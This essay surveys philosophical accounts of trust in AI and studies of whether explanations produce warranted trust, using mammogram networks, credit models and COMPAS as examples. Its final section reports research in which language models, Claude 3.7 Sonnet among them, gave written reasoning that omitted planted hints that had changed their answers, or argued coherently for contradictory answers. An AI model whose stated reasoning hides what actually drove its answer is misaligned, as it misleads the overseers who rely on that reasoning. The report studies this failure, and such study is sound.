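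Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his account of encapsulated interest, a patient trusts his doctor if he believes that she takes his interests into account because they are his. She may do this because she wants the relationship to continue. Hardin explicitly excluded machines: "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to his account with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys having sexual daydreams about them. He wants them to stay, so he looks after most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

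Richard Holton defined trust by the trustor's attitude rather than the trustee's motives. He argued that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", which means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley replied that people take this stance in many situations that have nothing to do with trust. A man may rely on his partner to cook dinner every night and treat her as a responsible person, but if she never agreed to cook, he has no right to feel betrayed when she doesn't.

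*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* builds on Holton's idea but makes trust a belief that can be a ground for reliance. It argues that people rely on things when doing so is worthwhile, but do not trust someone for that reason. A hospital short of radiologists, for example, has a strong practical reason to rely on a mammogram network, but the shortage is no reason to believe anything good about the network.

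Hawley's own account is that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Their motives don't matter, and the commitment can simply come with a job. This fits the cases of O'Neill's doctor and the unseen radiologist better than the goodwill account does, but it also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor in the water after a shipwreck, whose rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty and felt betrayed when they followed it.

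None of these accounts has won general agreement, and some philosophers have concluded that there are several kinds of trust. But a mammogram network does not obviously qualify for trust under any of the four. It has no feelings towards the patient and no interest in her coming back for the next screening. Nobody can sensibly hold it responsible for what it does. It has made no commitments, although the company that sells it may have.

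### Motives, obligations and blame

Hatherley turned this observation into an argument about medical AI in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. The trustor also has to believe that the trustee has suitable motives, such as goodwill, or to hold the trustee to an obligation.
2. An AI system has no motives. It has no obligations either, because it makes no sense to blame it when it fails.
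3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Hatherley bases the point about obligations on how people react to a medical error. Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, who then dies an avoidable death. Blaming the system would be misguided, and people would instead blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. By contrast, when a patient trusts a doctor with a task, the doctor usually becomes obliged to at least try to do it. Hatherley allows for exceptions, such as when someone trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth.

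The argument applies to simple tools as much as to deep networks. A judge can add up a Public Safety Assessment score by hand, but neither the score nor a network has goodwill. By this argument, making a model easier to understand would not make it possible to trust it. Others think opacity does matter. According to *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025), Fan holds that people cannot appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain, while Baron holds that they can if it has a sound record of past performance. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

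Hatherley also argues that little will change if AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients will go on trusting the doctor who interprets it. But if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, Hatherley expects that doctors will be obliged to defer to them. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust for the most important judgments, and their relationships with doctors may become shallower.

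This second step is weaker than the first. A doctor who follows a better source of advice may be doing what the patient trusts her to do. Brendan can trust his doctor to know when a network is better than she is, just as he trusts her to know when to send him to a specialist. How much trust remains probably depends on how much the doctor still decides and takes responsibility for. In Linköping, where a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, the network is much closer to the stethoscope than to a replacement for the doctor. Hatherley also deliberately limits the argument to trust between individual people and leaves aside trust in institutions, but a woman who goes for screening may trust the programme far more than any particular doctor in it.

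### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The first premise rests on the assumption that genuine trust always involves attributing motives or obligations to someone. Nguyen denies this. His first example is rock climbers, who talk about trusting their ropes. A beginner hanging halfway up a wall relies on the rope completely, since it is the only thing preventing a fall, but can't stop worrying about whether it will hold. An experienced climber relies on the rope just as much and hardly thinks about it. Both may have equally good evidence that modern ropes almost never break. In one training method, beginners repeatedly jump off on purpose until they are bored of falling onto the rope.

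According to Nguyen, a beginning climber only relies on the rope, while an experienced climber trusts it. Trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude tends to accept straight away that the thing will perform, and to set aside questions about whether they should accept this. The second tendency makes trust resistant to small doubts, though strong evidence can still break it. For example, a person who trusts the pavement does not start testing every step because of one uneven slab.

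The account also allows for distrust. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but distrusts it, so they check it before each step. On an ordinary hiking path, the same person may neither trust nor distrust the ground, and will start looking more carefully if it gets bumpy.

A rope cannot wrong anybody, so it is hard to explain how an object could betray someone. Nguyen says that people stop questioning things in order to make them part of how they think and act, much as they use their own memory or hands. When such a thing fails, people feel something sharper than disappointment. A car whose steering suddenly stops responding is alarming in a more personal way than a collapsing bookshelf, which is just annoying. After an earthquake, one woman wrote of being "betrayed by the ground underneath you". Critics can call this a metaphor. Nguyen doesn't think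 it is one, but adds that even if it were, there would have to be a reason why people choose it.

If this is right, there is something between mere reliance and trust in a person, and the first premise is false as a claim about all trust, though it may still be true of the kind Brendan has in his doctor. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, and does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. Surprisingly, the definition also implies that Kant's neighbours did trust him if they had stopped wondering whether he would come. It also implies that nearly everyone trusts the sun to rise, which Hatherley mentions as an obvious case of confidence without trust.

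In a reading room, the definition picks out a real difference. One radiologist might see a low score from the network and take it as settled that the image is normal. Another might use the same score but read each image as if it could be wrong. Both rely on the network, and only the first trusts it in this sense. The patient may do neither, because she may not know that the hospital uses a network. (Ferrario and colleagues have a related account, on which trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it.)

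The account describes only a state of mind, and someone can be in that state with a bad network as easily as with a good one. Being bored with falling does not make a climber any safer on a damaged rope. Nguyen recognizes this and warns against a technological kind of gullibility, in which people make new devices part of their thinking without considering how this makes them vulnerable. The danger is greater with complex technology, because its makers can change it, for example through a software update, without the user noticing.

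### Obligations that come from a function

The second premise was that AI systems have neither motives nor obligations. Few people would say that a network that reads mammograms has motives, although Durán and Pozzi list some philosophers who ascribe a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. The claim about obligations is easier to dispute. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that a thing can have obligations because it has a function.

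One account of trustworthy AI starts from the idea of a function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, so a heart should pump blood and is malfunctioning if it doesn't. This standard doesn't require hearts to have good intentions. Artefacts can get functions from two sources. A knife has a design function because its maker intended it to cut. It also has an etiological function, which comes from the history of its kind. Knives have cut things in the past, people found this useful, and that is part of why there are still knives. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it. How strong this disposition must be before people can simply call the system trustworthy depends on the context in which they are speaking.

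The two kinds of function can conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, yet it is obviously less trustworthy than a system that can find them. In their view, the etiological function overrides the design function. People keep making cancer-detection systems because such systems find tumours, so this one ought to find them too, whatever its designers intended. They think Hawley's commitment account cannot deal with this case as easily, because if a system's commitments come from its design, the bad system has kept all of them.

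The account also explains why some properties belong on a list of requirements for trustworthy AI and others don't. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their score. A diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, who often could not understand the explanation.

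In the cases so far, serving the system's purpose has also served the interests of the person affected by it. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, tests the account on YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It can do this very well while recommending conspiracy theories. If every function creates obligations that count towards trustworthiness, the recommender would be maximally trustworthy, which Carter considers absurd. Counting only functions of representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours or faces, would mean that most AI systems fail to be trustworthy, including a program like AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code.

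Rune Nyrup independently raised the first half of this problem and suggested a different source for the obligations. AI systems take part in social practices such as diagnosis, and Nyrup thinks their obligations come from the norms that should govern their role in the practice. Lending shows why this source might be better. If lenders keep using a credit model because it limits their losses from defaults, it can fulfil that function while being much less accurate for a small minority of applicants, who then have little reason to call it trustworthy.

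Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a murder when the boss orders one. The murder is abhorrent, but it does not make him a less trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms apply to how people use an AI system, and whether they use it at all, but have no bearing on how trustworthy the system is. They also reject Nyrup's alternative, because machines have replaced people in factories and it seems implausible that those machines became subject to moral norms by taking over a human role.

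This answer is consistent, but it makes the account much less interesting. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but his victim would be foolish to trust him. Someone who asks whether a credit model is trustworthy usually wants to know whether they can safely depend on it, and a borrower can't determine that from the lender's purpose.

Even in mammography, where patients and hospitals both want the network to find cancers, it isn't obvious which function counts. Hospitals may keep buying such networks partly because they save radiologists' time, as when Linköping dropped the second reader for images with low scores. Saving time would then be one of the network's functions, and a network could get better at it while getting worse at finding cancers. The account needs a way to rank the two functions, and the history of why people buy these networks may not provide one.

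Unfamiliar conditions raise a further difficulty. Kelp and Simion say that a thing ought to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car breaks no obligation. If a network misses cancers on images from a make of X-ray machine it was not trained on, whether it has failed depends on whether that machine counts as part of normal conditions. If it doesn't, the network has met all its obligations and remains trustworthy. The hospital needs to know whether the machine counts before it starts using the network.

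Whether Simion and Kelp's account refutes Hatherley depends on what counts as an obligation. Hatherley was talking about obligations that someone can be blamed for breaching, and Simion and Kelp do not show that AI systems have any of those. They show that a weaker sense of "should" applies to machines, the sense in which a heart should beat but is not to blame if it stops. They propose that trustworthiness requires only this weaker sense.

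Kelp and Simion's discussion of betrayal has the same gap. Fei Song objected that their account implies an AI system could betray its users, and they reply that this may be perfectly acceptable. They borrow an example from Hawley about a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. Others can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he has no duty to, so they can only be disappointed if he doesn't. Betrayal, they argue, requires a normative expectation, meaning an expectation about what someone or something ought to do. Since there are facts about what AI systems ought to do, people can have such expectations of them. But people also have normative expectations of toasters, and someone whose toaster breaks returns it to the shop without thinking that it has wronged them. If a broken toaster counts as betrayal, the term can no longer explain most of what Baier used it for.

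They have a better argument from ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's rusty one, and anyone who denies that cars can be trusted has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken. Their last argument is practical. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them and be harmed as a result. That would be a good reason to show patients the evidence, but it isn't a reason to think that a network is trustworthy.

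### Trust in the makers

Another response accepts that people cannot trust a model and says that they were never really trying to. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account and attribute it to Margit Sutrop: when people say that they trust an AI system, they trust the humans who designed and developed it. Sanford Goldberg makes a similar point about other products. Someone who feels betrayed when a phone breaks is really angry with the company that made it. This gives betrayal and blame a sensible target, and Hatherley could agree with all of it. (Philip Nickel divides things differently, allowing that people can trust the AI system itself but placing the responsibility on its designers.)

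Several parties could count as makers of a mammogram score. ScreenPoint Medical built and trained the network, someone at the hospital decided how to use its scores, including which ones call for a second reader, and a radiologist interprets the result. Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) therefore treats the whole network of people and technology as the object of trust. On this view, AI is trustworthy only if the technology is reliable and the people around it are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable.

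Nguyen has a more basic objection. A climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope is asking what has happened to that particular rope since it left the factory, not what its manufacturer intended. The makers of machine learning systems often do not understand how the systems work, so their good intentions guarantee even less.

Epic's original sepsis alarm supports this objection. A doctor at the University of Michigan could have thought well of the company and still have been right to doubt the alarm, which missed most of the cases there. A doctor might also think poorly of a company whose product has done well in several independent tests. Trust in the makers therefore helps in deciding whom to hold responsible and whose figures to believe, but it can't replace a judgment about the model.

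### Choosing a meaning for trust

Some of this dispute is about words. Hatherley and Nguyen could agree on every fact about a radiologist and a network and still disagree about whether to call their relationship trust. Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering would treat this as a choice about which concept of trust is best for people to have, rather than a question about what trust really is. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto.

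Either meaning of "trust" would probably do if everyone used the same one. They could keep the word for people, as when Brendan trusts his doctor, and call a good network reliable. Or they could use it for the unquestioning attitude, to distinguish just accepting a score from checking it. The trouble comes from mixing the two. A company may call its network trustworthy because it passed some tests, while a patient may take the word to mean that somebody is looking after her.

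Critics of the wider meaning of trust worry most about blame. They fear that people who speak of trusting a network will start to treat it as sharing responsibility for mistakes, which would suit the companies that sell it. The wider accounts do not imply this. Nguyen does not hold objects morally responsible, and Kelp and Simion apply moral norms to how people use an AI system. All three can still blame the company, the hospital or the radiologist for a missed cancer. The critics are predicting how people will react to a word, and testing that prediction takes evidence about people rather than another definition.

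Another drawback of the narrow meaning is that it rules out distrust along with trust. Distrusting someone is more than not relying on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person might not rely on a colleague because she is busy, and she would have no reason to be hurt. She might well be hurt to learn that the person distrusted her. Distrust is a kind of criticism, and it matters most to people who can't opt out, such as a defendant whose risk score the judge will see regardless. If only people can be trusted or distrusted, a defendant who says "I distrust this score" is making a category mistake, and the score's makers could dismiss the complaint on that ground. Under the wider meaning, the complaint makes sense, and the makers may feel more pressure to answer it.

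Defenders of the narrow meaning can reply that the defendant should distrust the court or the makers instead, and often that is more fitting. But with the sepsis alarm, someone could reasonably keep questioning the model without thinking badly of anyone, and "distrust" is a natural word for that. This seems a good reason to allow the wider meaning, as long as speakers make clear that they are not crediting the model with goodwill or excusing the people behind it.

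The choice also affects what the label "trustworthy AI" promises. Hatherley thinks that the European Union's expert group on AI, which published guidelines under that name in 2019, should have spoken of reliable AI, and notes that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, made a similar criticism. For a mammogram network, the views have these consequences, though not all of their authors discuss the label:

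| View | Can a patient distrust the network? | What "trustworthy" would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust needs motives or moral obligations | No, she can only decline to rely on it | Nothing more than reliability |
| Trust is an unquestioning attitude | Yes, by continuing to question its scores | That users can safely stop questioning it |
| Trustworthiness is fulfilling one's function | Yes, if she thinks it does its job badly | That it is disposed to do what such networks are for |
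| Trust in a model is trust in its makers | Only by distrusting the people behind it | That those people deserve trust |

One of these promises could hold for a network while another fails. The network might detect cancers reliably even though its makers hid its failures from buyers. Or it might be reliable on average but make rare mistakes that a person looking at the image would catch, so radiologists should keep questioning its results.

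## When trust is warranted, and what explanations add

A radiologist can stop questioning a network that has begun to miss cancers, so people need some way to tell whether their trust in a model is warranted. Computer scientists often say that explaining a model's predictions will make people trust it, but they seldom say what they mean by trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition that separates trust that depends on how good the model is from trust that people would have anyway. This distinction makes it possible to test what explanations do.

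### Contracts and causes

Under this definition, a person can trust a model only if they know that using it could lead to something bad and go ahead anyway. Jacovi and colleagues call this accepting vulnerability. A loan officer who uses a credit model risks a default, and an applicant risks being refused a loan they would have repaid. Someone who asks a model a question they can already answer isn't trusting it, because a wrong answer wouldn't hurt them.

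Trusting a model means trusting it to do something in particular, which is called a contract. The idea draws on Hawley's account of trust as belief in a commitment, but a contract can be any behaviour that people expect of a model in a given setting, such as diagnosing accurately or treating racial groups equally. Even a contract about accuracy needs to be specific. Suppose a credit model is right for half of all applicants, but an explanation reveals that it is right for 90% of those with a salary and 10% of the self-employed. A loan officer can now trust it to assess people with a salary, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

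For a person H, a model M and a contract C, the definitions are:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H distrusts M to C if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it, which holds if changing M's ability to maintain C could, in theory, change H's trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

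(Hatherley would call all of this reliance. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, even though the systems have none.)

Their example of a polished interface illustrates the last definition. A company with a big budget can afford both an accurate network and a polished interface, so the two tend to go together. A radiologist who trusts a network because its interface looks professional will therefore often be right. But if an update made the network worse and left the interface alone, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even while the network is excellent. A colleague who trusts the same network because of its record on their own patients has warranted trust, because that trust would fall as the record got worse.

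Trust is therefore warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) simplifies the idea to a grid, in which trusting a trustworthy model is warranted and trusting an untrustworthy one is not. The grid is easier to use, but it wrongly counts the radiologist who trusts a trustworthy model for its screen as having warranted trust. Miller's text implies as much by keeping the condition that trustworthiness must cause the trust.

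### The manipulation test

Nobody can tell from a radiologist's confidence alone what is causing it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

Researchers can test whether trust in a model is warranted by making the model less reliable and measuring how much users' trust falls. The more it falls, the more of it was warranted. With a mammogram network, they could do this safely on old exams by adding random errors to the scores and seeing whether radiologists begin to look harder at the images.

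Miller, one of the four people who proposed the definition, argues that studies of explanations usually leave out the second step. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them to rate their trust, and treat a higher rating as a success, even though a good explanation of a poor model should lower the rating. Miller recommends a design that Huber and colleagues used. Participants get to know two programs, one better than the other, with the help of an explanation method. They then choose which program should do each new task, without first seeing either program's answers. If the explanations help, participants will pick the better program more often.

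The test measures whether trust changes with quality, but trust can do that and still be too high. Suppose a network is right on 70% of difficult images and radiologists think it is right on 95%. Its makers improve it to 80%, and the radiologists' estimate rises to 98%. Their trust rose because the network got better, so some of it counts as warranted, yet they overestimated the network by 25 points before the improvement and 18 points after. Jacovi and colleagues note that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust. That name obscures the difference between trust that changes with quality and trust that matches it. Measures of appropriate reliance, which are based on whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, come closer to detecting excessive trust.

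The phrase "in theory" also makes the definition too easy to satisfy. Almost anyone would stop trusting a model that was made bad enough, for instance one that reported cancer in every image. If one such change is sufficient, even the radiologist who likes the screen has warranted trust. The definition doesn't say which way trust has to move either. A network might improve by admitting when it is unsure, and lose its users' trust as a result. An experiment based on this definition can avoid both problems by making changes of a realistic size and checking that trust moves in the right direction.

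The three-step test is harder to apply to trust that rests on someone else's judgment. A woman who goes for screening may know nothing about the network except that her hospital approved it. If the network got worse this afternoon, she would trust it just as much tomorrow, so by the three-step test her trust is unwarranted. That seems harsh if the hospital checks the results every month and would drop a network that had deteriorated, because her trust then does depend on how good the network is, though indirectly and with a delay. If the hospital approved the network once, on the vendor's figures, and never checked it again, her trust would feel the same to her but be unwarranted, because it would not depend on how good the network is.

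Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give other people warranted trust in a model. But they treat the choice of a trustworthy expert as a matter of trust between people, which they say their definition of warranted trust doesn't cover. They take the same view of trust in a model's developer. A patient has to depend on the hospital for nearly everything she believes about the network, so the definition leaves out the trust that matters most for her.

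### Trust from results and trust from reasoning

If trust should come from a model's trustworthiness, people need a way to detect it. Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways. Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from how the model reaches its decisions, as when a patient trusts a doctor who backs up a recommendation with respected studies.

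Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in an evaluation, whether an expert's opinion, a test set or the results of actual use. It is warranted only if a model must be able to keep the contract to pass the evaluation. The chest X-ray network's AUC of 0.931 didn't meet this standard, because the network could get a high score just by telling the hospitals apart. Epic's original figures for its sepsis model didn't meet it either, since they depended on a definition of sepsis that was of little use to doctors.

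Intrinsic trust requires that a person understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what the person already believes good reasoning looks like. Almost anyone can understand a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions. But if the tree diagnoses a rare blood disease, most people do not know which questions it should contain, so reading it gives them no reason to trust it. Even a modest belief can help someone recognize a bad model, such as knowing only that the number of commas in a document should not affect a decision.

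Agreement with a user's beliefs justifies trust in a model only as far as those beliefs are correct. A parole officer who wrongly thinks that tattoos predict reoffending will approve of a model that penalises tattoos. London raises the same worry about plausible theories in medicine. Intrinsic trust is probably safest when it depends on a narrow, well-supported belief, such as the belief that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

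Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, arguing that people don't need to see a model's reasoning at all. Trusting a model to keep a contract means estimating the probability that it will succeed, given everything known about its behaviour. People can collect that evidence by running the model on any cases they choose, so this access is enough even if the model is a black box. Reading a model is enough by itself only if the model is very simple. Programmers test their code as well as reading it, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" about a program.

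The asthma rule partly supports Shen. A doctor could have found it in an opaque network by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and seeing the predicted risk fall. But the doctor would have had to think to test for asthma, whereas a model that displays all its rules also reveals patterns nobody thought to look for. Running the model also couldn't show what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care, since the hospital had no such cases to compare the predictions with. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort in practice, and that looking inside a model can reduce the data needed and help when people can't say exactly what they want from the model.

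### A wolf detector that looked for snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any model. LIME makes many small changes to the input, such as deleting words or covering patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The user then sees which words or patches mattered most.

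To test LIME, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photos, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photos of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

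Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After LIME showed them which parts of each photo mattered, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is a large change for a small study, and it is in the right direction. But the study had no good classifier for comparison, so the explanations might have made the students suspicious of any model rather than helping them see what was wrong with this one. The students also answered the same questions twice about the same photos, so some may have spotted the snow just by looking again.

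Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the manipulation test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied partly on author names and message headers, which are useless for classifying other text. They trained the second on data with many of these clues removed.

| | Accuracy on similar posts | Accuracy on websites |
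|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Second classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations from both classifiers, and most picked the one that did better on websites. Their trust followed a real difference in quality. The task was fairly easy, though, because anyone can see that an author's name has nothing to do with whether a text is about God.

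### Apartment prices and beer reviews

LIME's explanations are approximations, so when one misleads somebody, the approximation may be to blame. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The researchers varied whether participants saw the weight of each feature or only the prediction, and whether the model had two features or eight. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

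The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, they estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and more typical American prices.

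The odd apartment works like the second step of the manipulation test, except that the case changes instead of the model. Trust should fall when a model meets a case it can't handle, but showing people the weights made it fall less. The later experiments suggest that people were busy reading the numbers and didn't notice the bathrooms. When participants had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the weights became better at correcting it. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups nearly vanished.

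Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help people and models make better decisions together. Earlier studies had often found that they do, but in most of them the model alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help, but the model was right 87.0% of the time. So the researchers chose tasks where people and the model were about equally good: judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people did each task in each condition, and they were paid more for accurate answers.

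Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a highlighted passage, and for the law school questions it was a short argument written by a person. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the answer and the confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the model's answer were right 88% of the time. The one-point difference could easily be chance, and adding explanations didn't significantly improve on showing the answer and confidence alone in the other two tasks either.

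On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. They became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out on average. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes. The researchers also tried arguing for the second-best answer when the model was unsure, and having a person pick the highlights. On beer reviews, 70% of people who got both changes called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate.

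These were low-stakes tasks for people recruited online, and the results may not apply to a doctor with years of training. Still, they are what one would expect if explanations mostly produced unwarranted trust. They don't really conflict with the results for LIME, because the tasks were different. The students and the readers of religious posts were judging a whole model and had time to look for a suspicious pattern, while the people pricing apartments or rating beers had to decide in each case whether the model's answer was wrong. Explanations seem to help much more with finding faults in a model than with catching its individual mistakes.

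A developer can deliberately mislead even someone with plenty of time. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a developer who finds that a model for predicting income is biased and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model so that the explanations no longer show it. The researchers showed that this works against several leading explanation methods, with little loss of accuracy. A regulator who saw only the retrained model would have no way of knowing that the developer had hidden the bias.

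### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018).

One of Rudin's arguments is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and a user can't tell where. Even an explanation that gives the same answers as the original can compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in criminal justice, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies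 that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica had therefore described a pattern in the scores rather than how COMPAS computes them.

Explanations for image networks are commonly maps of the areas that influenced the output. Rudin shows a photo of a husky with one map for the label "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute", and the two look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

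Her other main argument is that opacity often buys nothing. Many people assume that accurate models have to be complicated, but Rudin says there is often no significant difference when the data are already organised into meaningful features. Her main example is a set of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

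- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

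CORELS finds its rules by choosing the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is a hard computation, which is one reason people settle for opaque models. Another is money, since nobody can charge much for three rules that fit on a card.

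Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

The evidence for Rudin's position is strong for courts and lenders. The CORELS rules roughly match COMPAS, and FICO's scorecards came within 0.004 AUC of its best opaque model. The evidence is weaker for mammograms. Rudin says that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, but no short list of rules is enough to interpret an X-ray. Her requirement would permit an opaque network for mammograms until someone built an equally good interpretable one. People would also disagree about whether a gap like FICO's 0.004 counts as performing "equally well", and about which test should decide it.

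Rudin's argument about faithfulness works against explanations that imitate the entire model, but not against true statements about part of it, which don't have to reproduce the model. For example, "The predicted risk never falls when the number of past offences rises" could be exactly right about a model with a million parameters, and a defendant might find it useful.

Another reply is that an interpretable model helps only people who can interpret it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what supposedly interpretable models would predict, and how the prediction would change if the input did. People made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic operations increased. The apartment experiments are a stronger objection to Rudin, because people understood the simple model and still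 missed its errors. They weaken the idea that a judge with a readable score will notice when it is wrong. They don't undermine her point about troubleshooting, since a researcher who studies the model at leisure, as Caruana and colleagues did, is much more likely to find errors than someone pricing twelve apartments in a row.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Most of these studies used models that could not explain their outputs. Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they answer. The steps a doctor reads after asking about a diagnosis may not be what produced the answer, even if they resemble a colleague's thinking. They can therefore seem an ideal basis for intrinsic trust without meeting its first condition, that the person understands the model's true reasoning.

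Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions for models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out the reason for the change.

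The problem also occurs with ordinary questions that contain no planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers separately asked models whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers suspect a hidden bias towards yes or no. The rate of these contradictory answers was as high as 13% for one commercial model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

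The last figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's much worse result for the same model, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic looked only at answers that a hint had changed, and counted how often the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The second study could detect unfaithful reasoning only when it led to a contradiction. A low rate of contradictions is a good sign for the answers, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning behind them is complete.

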